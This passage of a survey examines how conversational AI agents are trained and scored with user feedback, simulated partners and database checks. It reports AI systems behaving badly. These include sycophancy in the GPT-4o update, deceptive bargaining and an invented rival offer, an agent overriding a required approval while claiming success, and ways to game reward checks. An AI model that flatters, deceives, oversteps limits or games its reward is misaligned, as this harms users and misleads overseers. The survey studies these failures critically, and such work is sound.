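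A direct test would compare the trained agents on real calls. It would take roughly 12,000 calls with each agent to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between 22.88 and 24.44 per cent. A large company could manage that as a final check, but not after each of the 70 training steps. Yang and colleagues recommend simulated customers for early exploration and high-risk situations, but say simulated customers shouldn't replace human feedback in the long run.

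### Reactions in ordinary chat logs

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes react to it without being paid. Some press a feedback button, and many more complain or rephrase their request in the next message.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its reward signal from the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so finding 100,000 different replies with hearts would take about 100 million messages. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

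In a live test, a moderate weight on hearts increased their frequency by 9.7 per cent, and a weight three times as large increased it by 28 per cent. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The model could also learn to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so an affectionate goodbye is an easy way to get one. This is over-optimisation, because hearts became more common for reasons that had little to do with how useful the conversation was.

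The reward model had seemed trustworthy before this because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots. But Han and colleagues had not trained any of those ten to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen when they trained one to do so. They also warn that long-term results, such as whether people keep using the service, can be much harder to predict.

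Written reactions are more common and contain more detail. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. People tried again and explained or hinted at what they wanted changed in 26.5 per cent of messages, and expressed approval in only 1.25 per cent. The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory replies using this feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Ten people who each compared 50 replies preferred the trained model to the original 72.6 per cent of the time.

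Most of the improvement depended on discarding poor examples. On an automated test of what users would prefer, training raised the score by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The filter relied on reward models, so the users' reactions alone were not enough. Jin and colleagues had also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logs with new ones from a Llama model, so the training data paired users' complaints with replies those users had never seen.

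Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the person complains that they wanted only one word. The method compares how likely each word of the answer was originally with how likely it would have been if the model had seen the complaint. Training then discourages the words that became less likely, here everything after "YES". This gives a signal for each word of each reply, and 14,000 conversations provided about 50,000 examples. The improvements were small. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on one test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on a test of following instructions.

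Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less successful in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Encouraging replies that people had praised and discouraging those they had criticised gave mixed results. Some people praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Training on replies rewritten to address complaints raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.09 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on a harder set from 26.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feedback is noisy.

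Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They asked models to improve unsatisfactory replies with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the feedback and 70 per cent without it, and a small model did so in 53 and 26 per cent. Where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that version in just 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's.

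These results show that a judge can overlook a correction that the user would notice, but the figures for real conversations are uncertain because another model assessed whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checks. Agreement was much better when the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and feedback helped there too, raising the small model's success rate from 43 to 78 per cent. So it is fairly clear that feedback helps a model repair the reply in question. It is less clear whether training on feedback helps the next user, because only 48 per cent of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest concerned personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe.

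Chat logs are also limited as a source of reward for conversations with a goal. WildChat conversations average 2.5 turns, and a complaint usually concerns the last reply. In the chair negotiation, a buyer who says "$92 is far too much" is bargaining, and a seller trained to avoid such complaints would learn to give in.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

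OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the ratings probably made the model more agreeable. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI does not separate the effects of these changes, so the account doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the sycophancy.

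Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they were unlikely to reveal that a model had learned to earn approval in the wrong way. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block a release even when trial results are good.

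The ratings also came too early to measure some of the harm, as with the invented offer in the chair sale. An angry employee may give a thumbs-up to a reply that supports quitting, then regret the decision a month later.

### The case for live users

Developers still have good reason to learn from the people who use their systems, because the agent is meant to serve them and success depends on what they want. A paid rater, a judge model or a simulated partner can only estimate what users want. Han and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on expert raters, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users.

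Live users also supply information that the model doesn't have. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the small model fixed twice as many real problems when it could see the user's complaint. A wider variety of users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from the conversations of 1,268 people than from an equally large set of conversations from only 10.

Even the $400,000 in the illustration would not buy this kind of feedback, because the people it paid would only be pretending to want a chair and would lose nothing by agreeing to pay $95. Su and colleagues had a similar problem when their paid callers forgot what they were supposed to be looking for. Participants in the persuasion experiments were also paid, but they were closer to live users because they discussed opinions they actually held.

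The GPT-4o case is evidence against treating immediate approval as the whole reward, but later feedback from the same users could have corrected the problem. OpenAI still describes user feedback as critical to its decisions. A more serious objection to training on live users is that a policy has to try things that may not work. This can do real harm when the policy is replying to someone in distress, while a bad opening offer only costs a seller a few dollars.

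One compromise is to train with simulated users and test with real ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this for assistants that must decide when to ask about an unclear request. Simulation provides the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and people evaluate the quality of the result and how much effort the conversation took. At the rates in the illustration, 400 test conversations would cost $1,000. That is easily affordable, but the donation study suggests that a test this size would detect only fairly large improvements.

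## How a simulated benchmark produces a reward

To train with simulated users, a developer needs software that can converse with the policy and score the conversation without human help. Simulated social benchmarks already do this, because researchers designed them to compare models automatically. Each one combines a set of scenarios, a simulated partner and a scorer.

### Scenarios, partners and scorers

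A *scenario* describes a situation and gives each party a goal, which is usually private. *Configuration*, the settings guide for the price negotiation simulator AgenticPay, shows a scenario that takes only a few lines of code. The seller opens at $150 and will accept no less than $80, while the buyer will pay no more than $120. Both limits are confidential, and the negotiation lasts at most 20 rounds. A developer can create thousands of scenarios with little effort by changing the numbers.

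The wording of a scenario can matter as much as its numbers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents schedule meetings. The agents succeeded roughly 90 per cent of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but 40 per cent when it described the calendars in ordinary language.

The *simulated partner* receives instructions containing the other person's goal and often a personality. It replies to each of the policy's utterances until the conversation ends.

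The *scorer* turns the conversation into a number. It can be a program that checks a recorded result, as in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, or a judge model that reads the transcript, as in SOTOPIA. The simulated partner can also supply the score, for example by rating its own mood at the end. In the chair negotiation, a program would look up the agreed price, a judge would rate how well the seller pursued its goal, and the simulated buyer would rate its satisfaction.

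### Using a test for training

OpenEnv is a common interface between environments like these and the programs that train models. The training program calls `reset` to start an episode, then `step` each time the policy acts. Each call to `step` returns the environment's response, a reward and a flag indicating whether the episode has ended.

In the chair example, calling `reset` would load the scenario and clear the buyer model's history. Calling `step` with the offer "I could do $92" would return the buyer's reply and a reward of zero. If the buyer later agreed to $88, the `step` call that produced the agreement would return a reward of 0.88 and end the episode.

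A researcher tests a policy by running many episodes and averaging the rewards. A developer can train the policy on the same episodes by using those rewards to update it, so any benchmark that runs automatically can supply a training reward.

A simulated partner also makes it possible to repeat a scenario exactly, which GRPO requires. A person who has already haggled over the chair will approach a second attempt differently, but a language model with a cleared history has no memory of the first.

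Automatic scoring can introduce errors. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. Whenever the scorer was unavailable, the system gave the painting a score of zero, which penalised the model for computer failures until the developer excluded those attempts. In a negotiation, a buyer model that stopped responding could similarly look like a buyer who had walked away.

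A policy's score on the scenarios it trained on does not show how it would handle new ones, so researchers usually set some scenarios aside for testing. But if training and testing use the same partner and scorer, a policy that has learned to exploit a quirk in either can still score high on new scenarios.

### The three dialogues in LMRL Gym

Abdulhai and colleagues designed LMRL Gym for both testing and training. Each of its eight tasks has a simulator for online training and a set of recorded episodes for offline training. Five tasks are text games: a maze, finding things in a house, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. The other three are dialogues.

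In *Twenty Questions*, the policy asks yes-or-no questions to identify one of 158 objects. In *Guess My City*, it tries to work out which of 100 large cities its partner comes from, and can also ask open-ended questions. In *Car Dealer*, it sells a car to a buyer who has a budget and a list of preferred features.

To make the data for the guessing games, Abdulhai and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 play both sides of 1,000 conversations. They used these to train two smaller models, one to ask questions and one to answer them. The two models then talked to each other to produce 100,000 conversations for each game. (The smaller models are GPT-2 medium according to the paper's main text, but FLAN-T5-XL according to its appendix.) The answering model also serves as the simulated partner, so its behaviour comes largely from GPT-3.5's behaviour in the original conversations. A similar process produced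 19,000 conversations for Car Dealer.

Both guessing games have the same reward for each question:

r = 0 if the question names the right answer, and −1 otherwise

In Twenty Questions, a policy that names the hidden object on its 14th question has a return of −13, and one that never names it has a return of −20. An informative question such as "Is it alive?" lowers the return by 1, the same as a wrong guess, but it leads to a higher return overall if it shortens the game. A program decides whether a guess is correct by checking that the hidden object is the only noun in the question and comes at the end. This prevents the policy from winning by listing several objects at once.

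In the documentation for their code, Abdulhai and colleagues define the reward for Car Dealer as the final purchase price, though the paper's appendix gives no formula. They must have rescaled the price, because the average return in the recorded conversations is 0.56. Each buyer either loves discounts, wants many features or is impatient. The recorded sellers have three styles, each suited to one type of buyer. To do well with all three types, the policy has to infer which type the buyer is.

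### Scores by training method

Abdulhai and colleagues compared six training methods, along with GPT-4, which received instructions and examples but no further training. Two of the methods learn from recorded conversations by estimating returns. *Monte Carlo returns* trains a model to predict the return that followed each point in the recordings, then makes words with higher predicted returns more likely. *ILQL* (implicit language Q-learning) can also combine good moves that never appear together in one recording.

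The table gives the results for the three dialogues and two of the games. A score of 0 means the minimum return, 50 the average in the recorded data and 100 the maximum. In Twenty Questions, these returns are −20, −17.3 and −12.6, so GPT-4's average return of −13.0 becomes a score of 50 + 50 × (4.3 ÷ 4.7), or 95.7.

| Method | Twenty Questions | Guess My City | Car Dealer | Wordle | Chess endgames |
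|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 57.1 | 30.0 | 44.5 | 79.9 | 35.1 |
| Cloning the best recordings | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 79.1 | 17.7 |
| Monte Carlo returns | 87.1 | 88.0 | 57.2 | 94.9 | 50.2 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | 75.0 | 46.3 | 97.7 | 45.8 |
| PPO, online | 72.9 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 84.2 | 77.5 |
| Cloning its own best episodes, online | 55.2 | 31.6 | 40.4 | 95.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4, no further training | 95.7 | 92.3 | 53.5 | 15.4 | 0 |

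The best training method was Monte Carlo returns in all three dialogues, ILQL in Wordle and the mazes, and PPO in chess and the endgames. Abdulhai and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation across all tasks is true only of the best reinforcement learning method for each task. Each of the three methods lost to some form of imitation on at least one task. In Car Dealer, for example, cloning the best recordings scored higher than both ILQL and PPO.

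The dialogue results surprised the researchers because ILQL is, in principle, the more capable of the two offline methods. The researchers suggest that ILQL may be harder to scale to tasks with complex text.

Some of the published scores don't match the returns they are based on. In Guess My City, behaviour cloning had an average return of −17.0, better than the recordings' average of −18.8. By the paper's formula, its score should be about 59, not the published 30. Training on Monte Carlo returns is still the best method by the original returns, but its lead over imitation is smaller than the table shows.

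Perfect play would score above 100. A guesser that knew all 158 objects and could halve the possibilities with each question would need about eight questions to identify the right one and a ninth to name it. Its return would be about −8, well above the −12.6 that counts as 100.

GPT-4 did best in both guessing games, even though it wasn't trained on them. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3.5 generated the data used to build the simulators. If so, part of GPT-4's score reflects its similarity to GPT-3.5, and it might lose some of this advantage with a simulator built from other data.

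The trained policies were all versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers kept them small so that people with limited computing resources could use the benchmark.

### Later versions of the guessing games

Abdulhai and colleagues published LMRL Gym at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. By then other researchers had begun to adapt Twenty Questions, and some found problems with earlier uses of it. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) knew of only two earlier studies that had trained a policy online in the game. Both used only 157 words and set none aside for testing, so a policy could have scored well by learning the list.

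Auzina and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen3 model answered its questions. They used 1,000 words for reinforcement learning and 433 others for the final test. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model guessed 13.3 per cent of the test words within 20 questions. GRPO with one advantage for the whole game raised this to 24.4 per cent, and a method that also rewarded useful questions during the game raised it to 33.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters but had no special training for the game, guessed 14.4 per cent.

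They also tested whether the policy had adapted only to its training partner. It succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time with that partner, 31.2 per cent with a much larger Qwen3 model and 37.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2, so most of the skill carried over to other simulated partners.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) replaces the hidden object in Twenty Questions with a secret number, usually between 1 and 100. A language model still answers the questions, but a program can count exactly how many numbers remain possible. The main reward for each question is the share of the remaining numbers that the answer rules out. Asking whether the number is even earns 0.5 at the start of the game, and asking again earns nothing. This makes progress much easier to measure, but the task is less like an ordinary conversation.

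### Testing algorithms and training agents

Researchers claim that simulated benchmarks can show which training algorithms work better. A stronger claim is that these benchmarks can train agents for use with real people.

Abdulhai and colleagues originally made the weaker claim. They wrote that their goal was to test algorithms on tasks hard enough to suggest how well those algorithms would work with data from real people, not "to benchmark whether LLMs are good at talking to humans". They warned that a simulated partner's responses may differ drastically from human behaviour. In a 2025 summary for general readers, they describe the broader purpose of helping researchers "train and evaluate" language models that can act as agents with goals.

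Other researchers make the stronger claim directly. *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents with simulated users, calls its approach "a practical pathway for developing robust user-centric agentic models". The argument for training real agents in this way has four premises:

1. The score measures the goal, so a higher-scoring conversation is better in the way the developer cares about.
2. The score stays valid when training pushes the policy to raise it.
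3. The simulated partner reacts as people do.
4. Skill gained in simulation carries over to conversations with people.

Car Dealer shows how the first premise can fail. The reward is the sale price, so persuading buyers to exceed their budgets counts as success. In one example, a seller trained with Monte Carlo returns sells an Audi for $75,000 to a buyer with a $70,000 budget who has said, "I really can't go over my budget." A dealer who also wants customers to return needs a different score.

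The second premise fails when training causes over-optimisation. Suppose the model that answers the questions in Twenty Questions also judged whether guesses were correct. If it accepted guesses that named several candidates in one question, a policy might learn to make them. The noun check in LMRL Gym would reject such guesses. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an actual case outside dialogue, in which a model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Automatic checks rewarded it for shapes that resembled a bicycle even though it hadn't learned to draw the bird.

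Another Car Dealer conversation, this one from the recorded data, makes the third premise look doubtful. A buyer with a limit of $10,000 wants a Honda that costs $15,000. The seller states the price five times, without offering a discount or an argument, and the buyer then agrees to pay it. A real buyer with a firm limit would probably leave. If the simulated buyer learned from enough conversations like this one, a policy trained with it could learn to repeat the price as a sales technique.

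Abdulhai and colleagues asked 16 people to rate how natural some of the conversations seemed. About 59 per cent of the ratings for conversations involving a trained policy were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 56 per cent for conversations generated by GPT. This suggests that training did not make the language noticeably less natural. The ratings don't show that real people would have made the same decisions as the simulated ones, because a simulated buyer can sound natural and still give in too easily.

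The fourth premise depends only partly on the third. A realistic partner doesn't guarantee that skill will carry over, because real users may bring problems that none of the scenarios covered, and an unrealistic partner may still teach something useful. Auzina and colleagues trained their policy only on Twenty Questions, but it also beat the GRPO version by 11 percentage points in a simulated customer-service task. A habit of asking informative questions seems to help in both tasks. The customers were also language models, so this is evidence of transfer between simulations, and only tests on people can show whether the skill transfers to them.

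A developer who could run such tests cheaply would only need to know that the trained agent does better with people and that the score measures what matters. The third premise would be unnecessary. A realistic partner is important mainly because it gives a reason to expect good results before anyone runs the test.

The weaker claim does not depend on most of these premises. The third and fourth are unnecessary because researchers can use the chess tasks to compare algorithms even though nobody expects the policies to talk to people. The score also does not have to measure anything valuable. Even if the sale price is a poor measure of good service, researchers can still use it to tell which algorithm is better at planning a conversation to raise the price.

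The second premise still matters somewhat. If one algorithm wins by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, its win may not predict how well it will perform elsewhere.

The weaker claim also assumes that an algorithm that does well on the benchmark will do well on the tasks researchers ultimately care about. The results from LMRL Gym give mixed support for this. A researcher who tested only on the mazes would choose ILQL, and one who tested only on chess endgames would choose PPO, but Monte Carlo returns did better than both in the dialogues. The same training method did best in all three dialogues, which is somewhat reassuring. But all three used data generated in the same way and small policies from the same family, so they provide limited evidence about which algorithm would work best for a much larger model in conversation with people.

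## Rewards a program can check

In Twenty Questions, a program can check whether a guess is right by comparing it with the stored name of the hidden object. Other *end-state checks* work the same way. The scenario's designer sets the right result in advance, and a program compares it with the record the conversation leaves. That record can be a single guess, an agreed division of goods or a whole database.

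### Finding a half-remembered film

One early example predates large language models. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, trained KB-InfoBot, an agent that helps people find a film when they remember only a few details. It asks about one detail at a time, such as an actor or the age rating, and ends the conversation by listing its five best matches. Each simulated user had a target film, so a program could look up the film's rank r in the list and compute the final reward:

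reward = max(0, 2(1 − (r − 1)/5)) if the film is in the list, and −1 otherwise

The reward is 2 for first place and drops by 0.4 for each lower place. Each turn also subtracts 0.1, and a conversation longer than ten turns counts as a failure.

We can apply this formula, without discounting, to two conversations that people later had with the agent. In the first, the person remembered that Peter Greene had acted in a family comedy and that critics had rated it 6.5. The agent gave its list after four turns, with the right film in third place. The list adds 2(1 − 2/5) = 1.2 and the turns subtract 0.4, so the total reward is 0.8. In the second, the right film was seventh in the agent's ranking after the first turn. The agent then asked for the critics' rating three times and got three different answers, and the film dropped below fortieth place. After six turns, the reward is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

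The formula trades speed against accuracy. Moving the film up one place adds as much reward as saving four turns. Getting it into the list, even in last place, adds 1.4 to the reward, so another question is worthwhile if it raises the chance of this by at least about seven percentage points.

One version of the agent used hand-written rules to interpret what users typed. With a database of 428 films, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time with simulated users and 74 per cent with people. A second version learned to interpret the text. It succeeded 83 per cent of the time with simulated users but did poorly with people, who used words outside the simulator's small vocabulary. The reward was equally accurate for both versions, but the second still adapted too closely to the simulator it trained with.

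### Dividing books, hats and balls

A program can score a negotiation, even though the right result is not a single item, if each side's interests have numerical values. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task of dividing books, hats and balls that Jiang and colleagues later used. Two negotiators see the same five to seven items, and each has private values for them that total 10 points. When they finish talking, each separately enters the division they believe they agreed on. Each scores the value of their items if the entries match, and both score zero if the entries differ or there is no deal. Because the negotiators enter the division themselves, the program can score the result without interpreting the conversation.

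The reward also doesn't require ordinary English. When Lewis and colleagues let two models learn by negotiating with each other, the models' language drifted from human language. The researchers therefore trained one model against a fixed partner that imitated people, and after every four reinforcement learning updates they gave it one update on human conversations. Even so, the trained model became slightly worse at predicting what people wrote. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of this increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

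The table shows average points, with failed negotiations counted as zero. Before each turn, the version with planning simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each of ten possible replies, then sends the reply with the best average result.

| Agent | Points against the imitation model | Deals reached | Points against people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
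| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Lewis and colleagues' agents from 6.2 to 6.4 points in the deals they reached with people. But people walked away more often, so the average over all negotiations fell. The paper's conclusion that the trained agents outperformed imitation is therefore true only of the deals they reached. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in.

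The agents also learned to ask for things they didn't want. In one negotiation, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the four books, which were worthless to it, as if this were a concession, and scored 10 out of 10. Lewis and colleagues found many such cases and describe them as deception. A single example might only show that the agent opened by asking for too much. The reward is the same either way, because the points depend only on who gets which items.

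### Comparing two databases

Customer service leaves a larger record, because an agent can change orders, bookings and refunds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a policy document, talks to a simulated customer, and uses software tools to read or change a database. When the conversation ends, a program computes:

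r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the task requires. The reward is 0 if either factor is 0.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must record the return of the bottle, change nothing else and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise follow any order and use any wording. The program only searches for the digits, so an agent that matched the amounts to the wrong options would also pass.

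This comparison works only if each task has one correct final database. If the instructions didn't mention a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, and an agent that acted correctly could produce a database that doesn't match the expected one. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks it rarely or never passed.

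τ-bench also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If an agent passes three of four attempts, its average success rate is 0.75, but its pass^2 is 0.5 because three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent.

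A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, added 114 telecommunications tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in these tasks can also operate the tools, as in real technical support. According to the wiki page *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru, the maintainers released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrected tasks, spoken conversations and a banking domain, and they now mark the original version as outdated.

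### Eight environments in UserRL

*UserRL* adapts τ-bench as one of eight environments where agents interact with simulated users. Agents train in this environment and four others, which involve planning a trip, solving a story puzzle, working out a hidden mathematical rule and changing someone's mind. The other three, reserved for testing, involve clarifying a vague request, guessing what the user is thinking of and answering questions with a search engine. In all eight, the agent can only send a message, search or submit an answer, so one training program can run them all.

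The environments can give a reward at every turn. GRPO compares attempts by their whole-conversation scores, which the researchers calculated by adding up the turn rewards, with or without discounting later ones (γ = 0.8). With discounting, a correct guess worth 1 point adds 0.64 to the score on turn 3 but only 0.21 on turn 8. The researchers also tried several ways of assigning credit to individual turns, including treating every turn equally.

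Discounting the whole-conversation score made a larger difference than the choice of turn rewards. When turns were treated equally, discounting raised the average test score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.565, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.466 to 0.527. With discounting, the choice of turn rewards changed the averages by less than 0.04. Using the raw turn rewards made training collapse because most turns earned zero, including those with useful questions.

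Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the models to imitate 1,000 successful conversations generated by GPT-4o, which more than doubled the final scores in some environments. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user also generally gave better results than training with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. But GPT-4o also simulated the user in the tests, so part of this advantage may come from using the same model in training and testing.

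The average scores are a rough guide because trip planning makes up nearly half of the test tasks. In the τ-bench environment, the larger model passed 30 of 165 tasks with discounting and 35 without it, while the smaller model passed 33 with discounting and 22 without. The advantage of discounting is therefore less certain when the reward depends only on the end state than it is across the whole collection.

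In the mathematical environment of *UserRL*, a program checks whether the agent's number is correct to within a millionth. But in six of the eight environments, a language model determines at least part of the score, so the paper's description of task completion as "strictly rule-based" is only partly true. For example, the model decides whether a guess names the right thing, or how well an explanation of a story matches the hidden solution. A program then applies fixed rules to these judgments but can't correct wrong ones.

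The researchers also had five doctoral students play the user in two of the environments. In the guessing game, the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 56 per cent with the simulated user to 78 per cent with the students. The game was easier with the students because they sometimes gave hints, while the simulated user answered only yes, no or maybe. The result shows that the model could use hints from people, but it is weak evidence that training with simulated users prepares a model for ordinary customers.

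### Training on the final state in ThinkingBox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a more recent system that uses the end-state check as the entire reward. Microsoft developed it to train and test agents on office work. Its 507 test tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of support for a company's own staff. A program compares the final database with the expected one and looks for wrong values, missing changes and extra changes. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent that makes five of six required changes gets the same reward as one that makes none.

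*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) gives an example in which customer satisfaction would be misleading. A traveller asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. These attempts failed the check because the booking had changed. In an earlier post, Microsoft described the reverse problem, in which an agent confirmed a traveller's special request but left the field for it empty. Someone reading the transcript could easily miss either error.

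Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 other tasks. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a task earns the same reward, so they chose tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and replaced any group of eight attempts that all passed or all failed. After 50 training steps, the model's success rate on the test tasks had risen from 51.7 to 60.8 per cent, roughly level with GPT-6 Astra at 58.3 per cent and behind Claude Opus 5 at 66.5 per cent. The success rate rose in all five domains, by between about 4 points in retail and more than 14 in support for a bank's staff.

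The model also became more reliable. Kundu and Milletari report that it passed 107 tasks in all 20 attempts, up from 38, and that in the hotel task it left the booking and payments unchanged every time. The paper gives a higher starting figure, equivalent to about 55 tasks, but the improvement is large from either starting point.

The training schedule implies about 7,200 conversations (50 steps, 18 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task), plus any replacements. At the rates in the earlier cost example, paying people to play the customers would have cost about $18,000, far less than $400,000.

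### Is an end-state check objective?

Yao and colleagues argue that comparing databases can replace "subjective and noisy human judgments". This is true in that the program always gives the same record the same score, whereas two people reading a transcript might disagree about whether the agent succeeded. But the program can also make the same mistake every time.

According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a public leaderboard for AI agents, 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions.

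A wrong answer key does more damage in training than in testing, where it only lowers the agent's score on one task. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a task with a wrong key. Seven are correct and earn 0, and one gives the same wrong answer as the key and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the wrong attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each correct one about −0.38, which trains the agent to make the mistake more often.

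A correct answer key can also let a useless agent pass. Some τ-bench tasks require the agent to refuse a request that the airline's policy forbids. If the task requires no other changes, the expected database is identical to the original. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, unless its messages must contain particular information. An agent trained on many such tasks could learn that doing nothing is often rewarded.

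Benchmark developers have fixed some of these problems. Princeton offers a version of the airline test without the 24 faulty tasks, and Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has added many user corrections to the airline, retail and telecommunications tasks. Separately, Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* explains that the leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because it had run the agent with instructions whose examples included tasks from the test.

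For ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues had reviewers inspect every task and confirm that its check would reject an agent that did nothing. They also excluded tasks with more than one defensible ending. These steps make the scores more trustworthy, but the exclusion leaves out a common part of customer service. When a parcel arrives late, one good employee might refund the delivery fee and another might offer a voucher. A program could accept both if the designer listed them in advance, but someone would still have to decide which responses belong on the list.

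Even a correct answer key covers only what the agent records. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the check doesn't include the agent's final message to the customer. An agent could cancel a booking correctly, tell the traveller that it was still valid and receive the full reward. In the other 30 tasks, a language model checks the final message, for example for confidential information about a hotel. Li and colleagues did not extend this to every task because a language model's judgments vary, which would have made the main score less consistent.

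τ-bench has a similar gap. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after returning an item without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. τ-bench can check an agent's actions and messages in more detail, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that the main reward leaves out these extra checks in most tasks.

### The database after the chair sale

Suppose a database records who bought the chair and for how much. In the earlier example, the buyer refused to go above $76 until the seller invented a rival offer, and then paid $80. An honest sale at $80 would leave the same record, so any program that uses only the record must give both sales the same reward of 0.80. The lie raised the price and therefore the reward, so training makes such lies more likely.

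The designer could add more to the record. τ-bench's payment tool rejects any payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. A similar tool could require the seller to register every rival offer and could reject any that didn't exist. The seller then couldn't register a false offer, but could still mention one in conversation.

The buyer's grudge is harder to record because it begins when they discover the lie, days after the simulated conversation has ended. The database also has no entry for trust. The designer could tell the simulated buyer the truth and ask how it feels about the seller, but the reward would then depend on a language model's answer.

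The lost repeat business would at least appear in a real shop's accounts. After the friendly sale, the seller earned $125 from the buyer in a month, compared with $80 after the lie. A designer could extend the simulation by a month and reward total sales. The program would add up the purchases correctly, but a language model would generate the buyer's choice to return or not, so the total would be only as reliable as that model's prediction of how a deceived customer behaves.

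## Rewards from a judge's score of the conversation

A program that reads only the sales record can't distinguish an honest sale at $80 from one that depended on an invented offer. A judge model reads the whole conversation, so its score can reflect the lie or the buyer's irritation. It can also score conversations that produce no such record, such as an apology to a friend. According to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), most methods for training social agents rely on a judge's scores, often using SOTOPIA's scoring system.

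### SOTOPIA's seven scores

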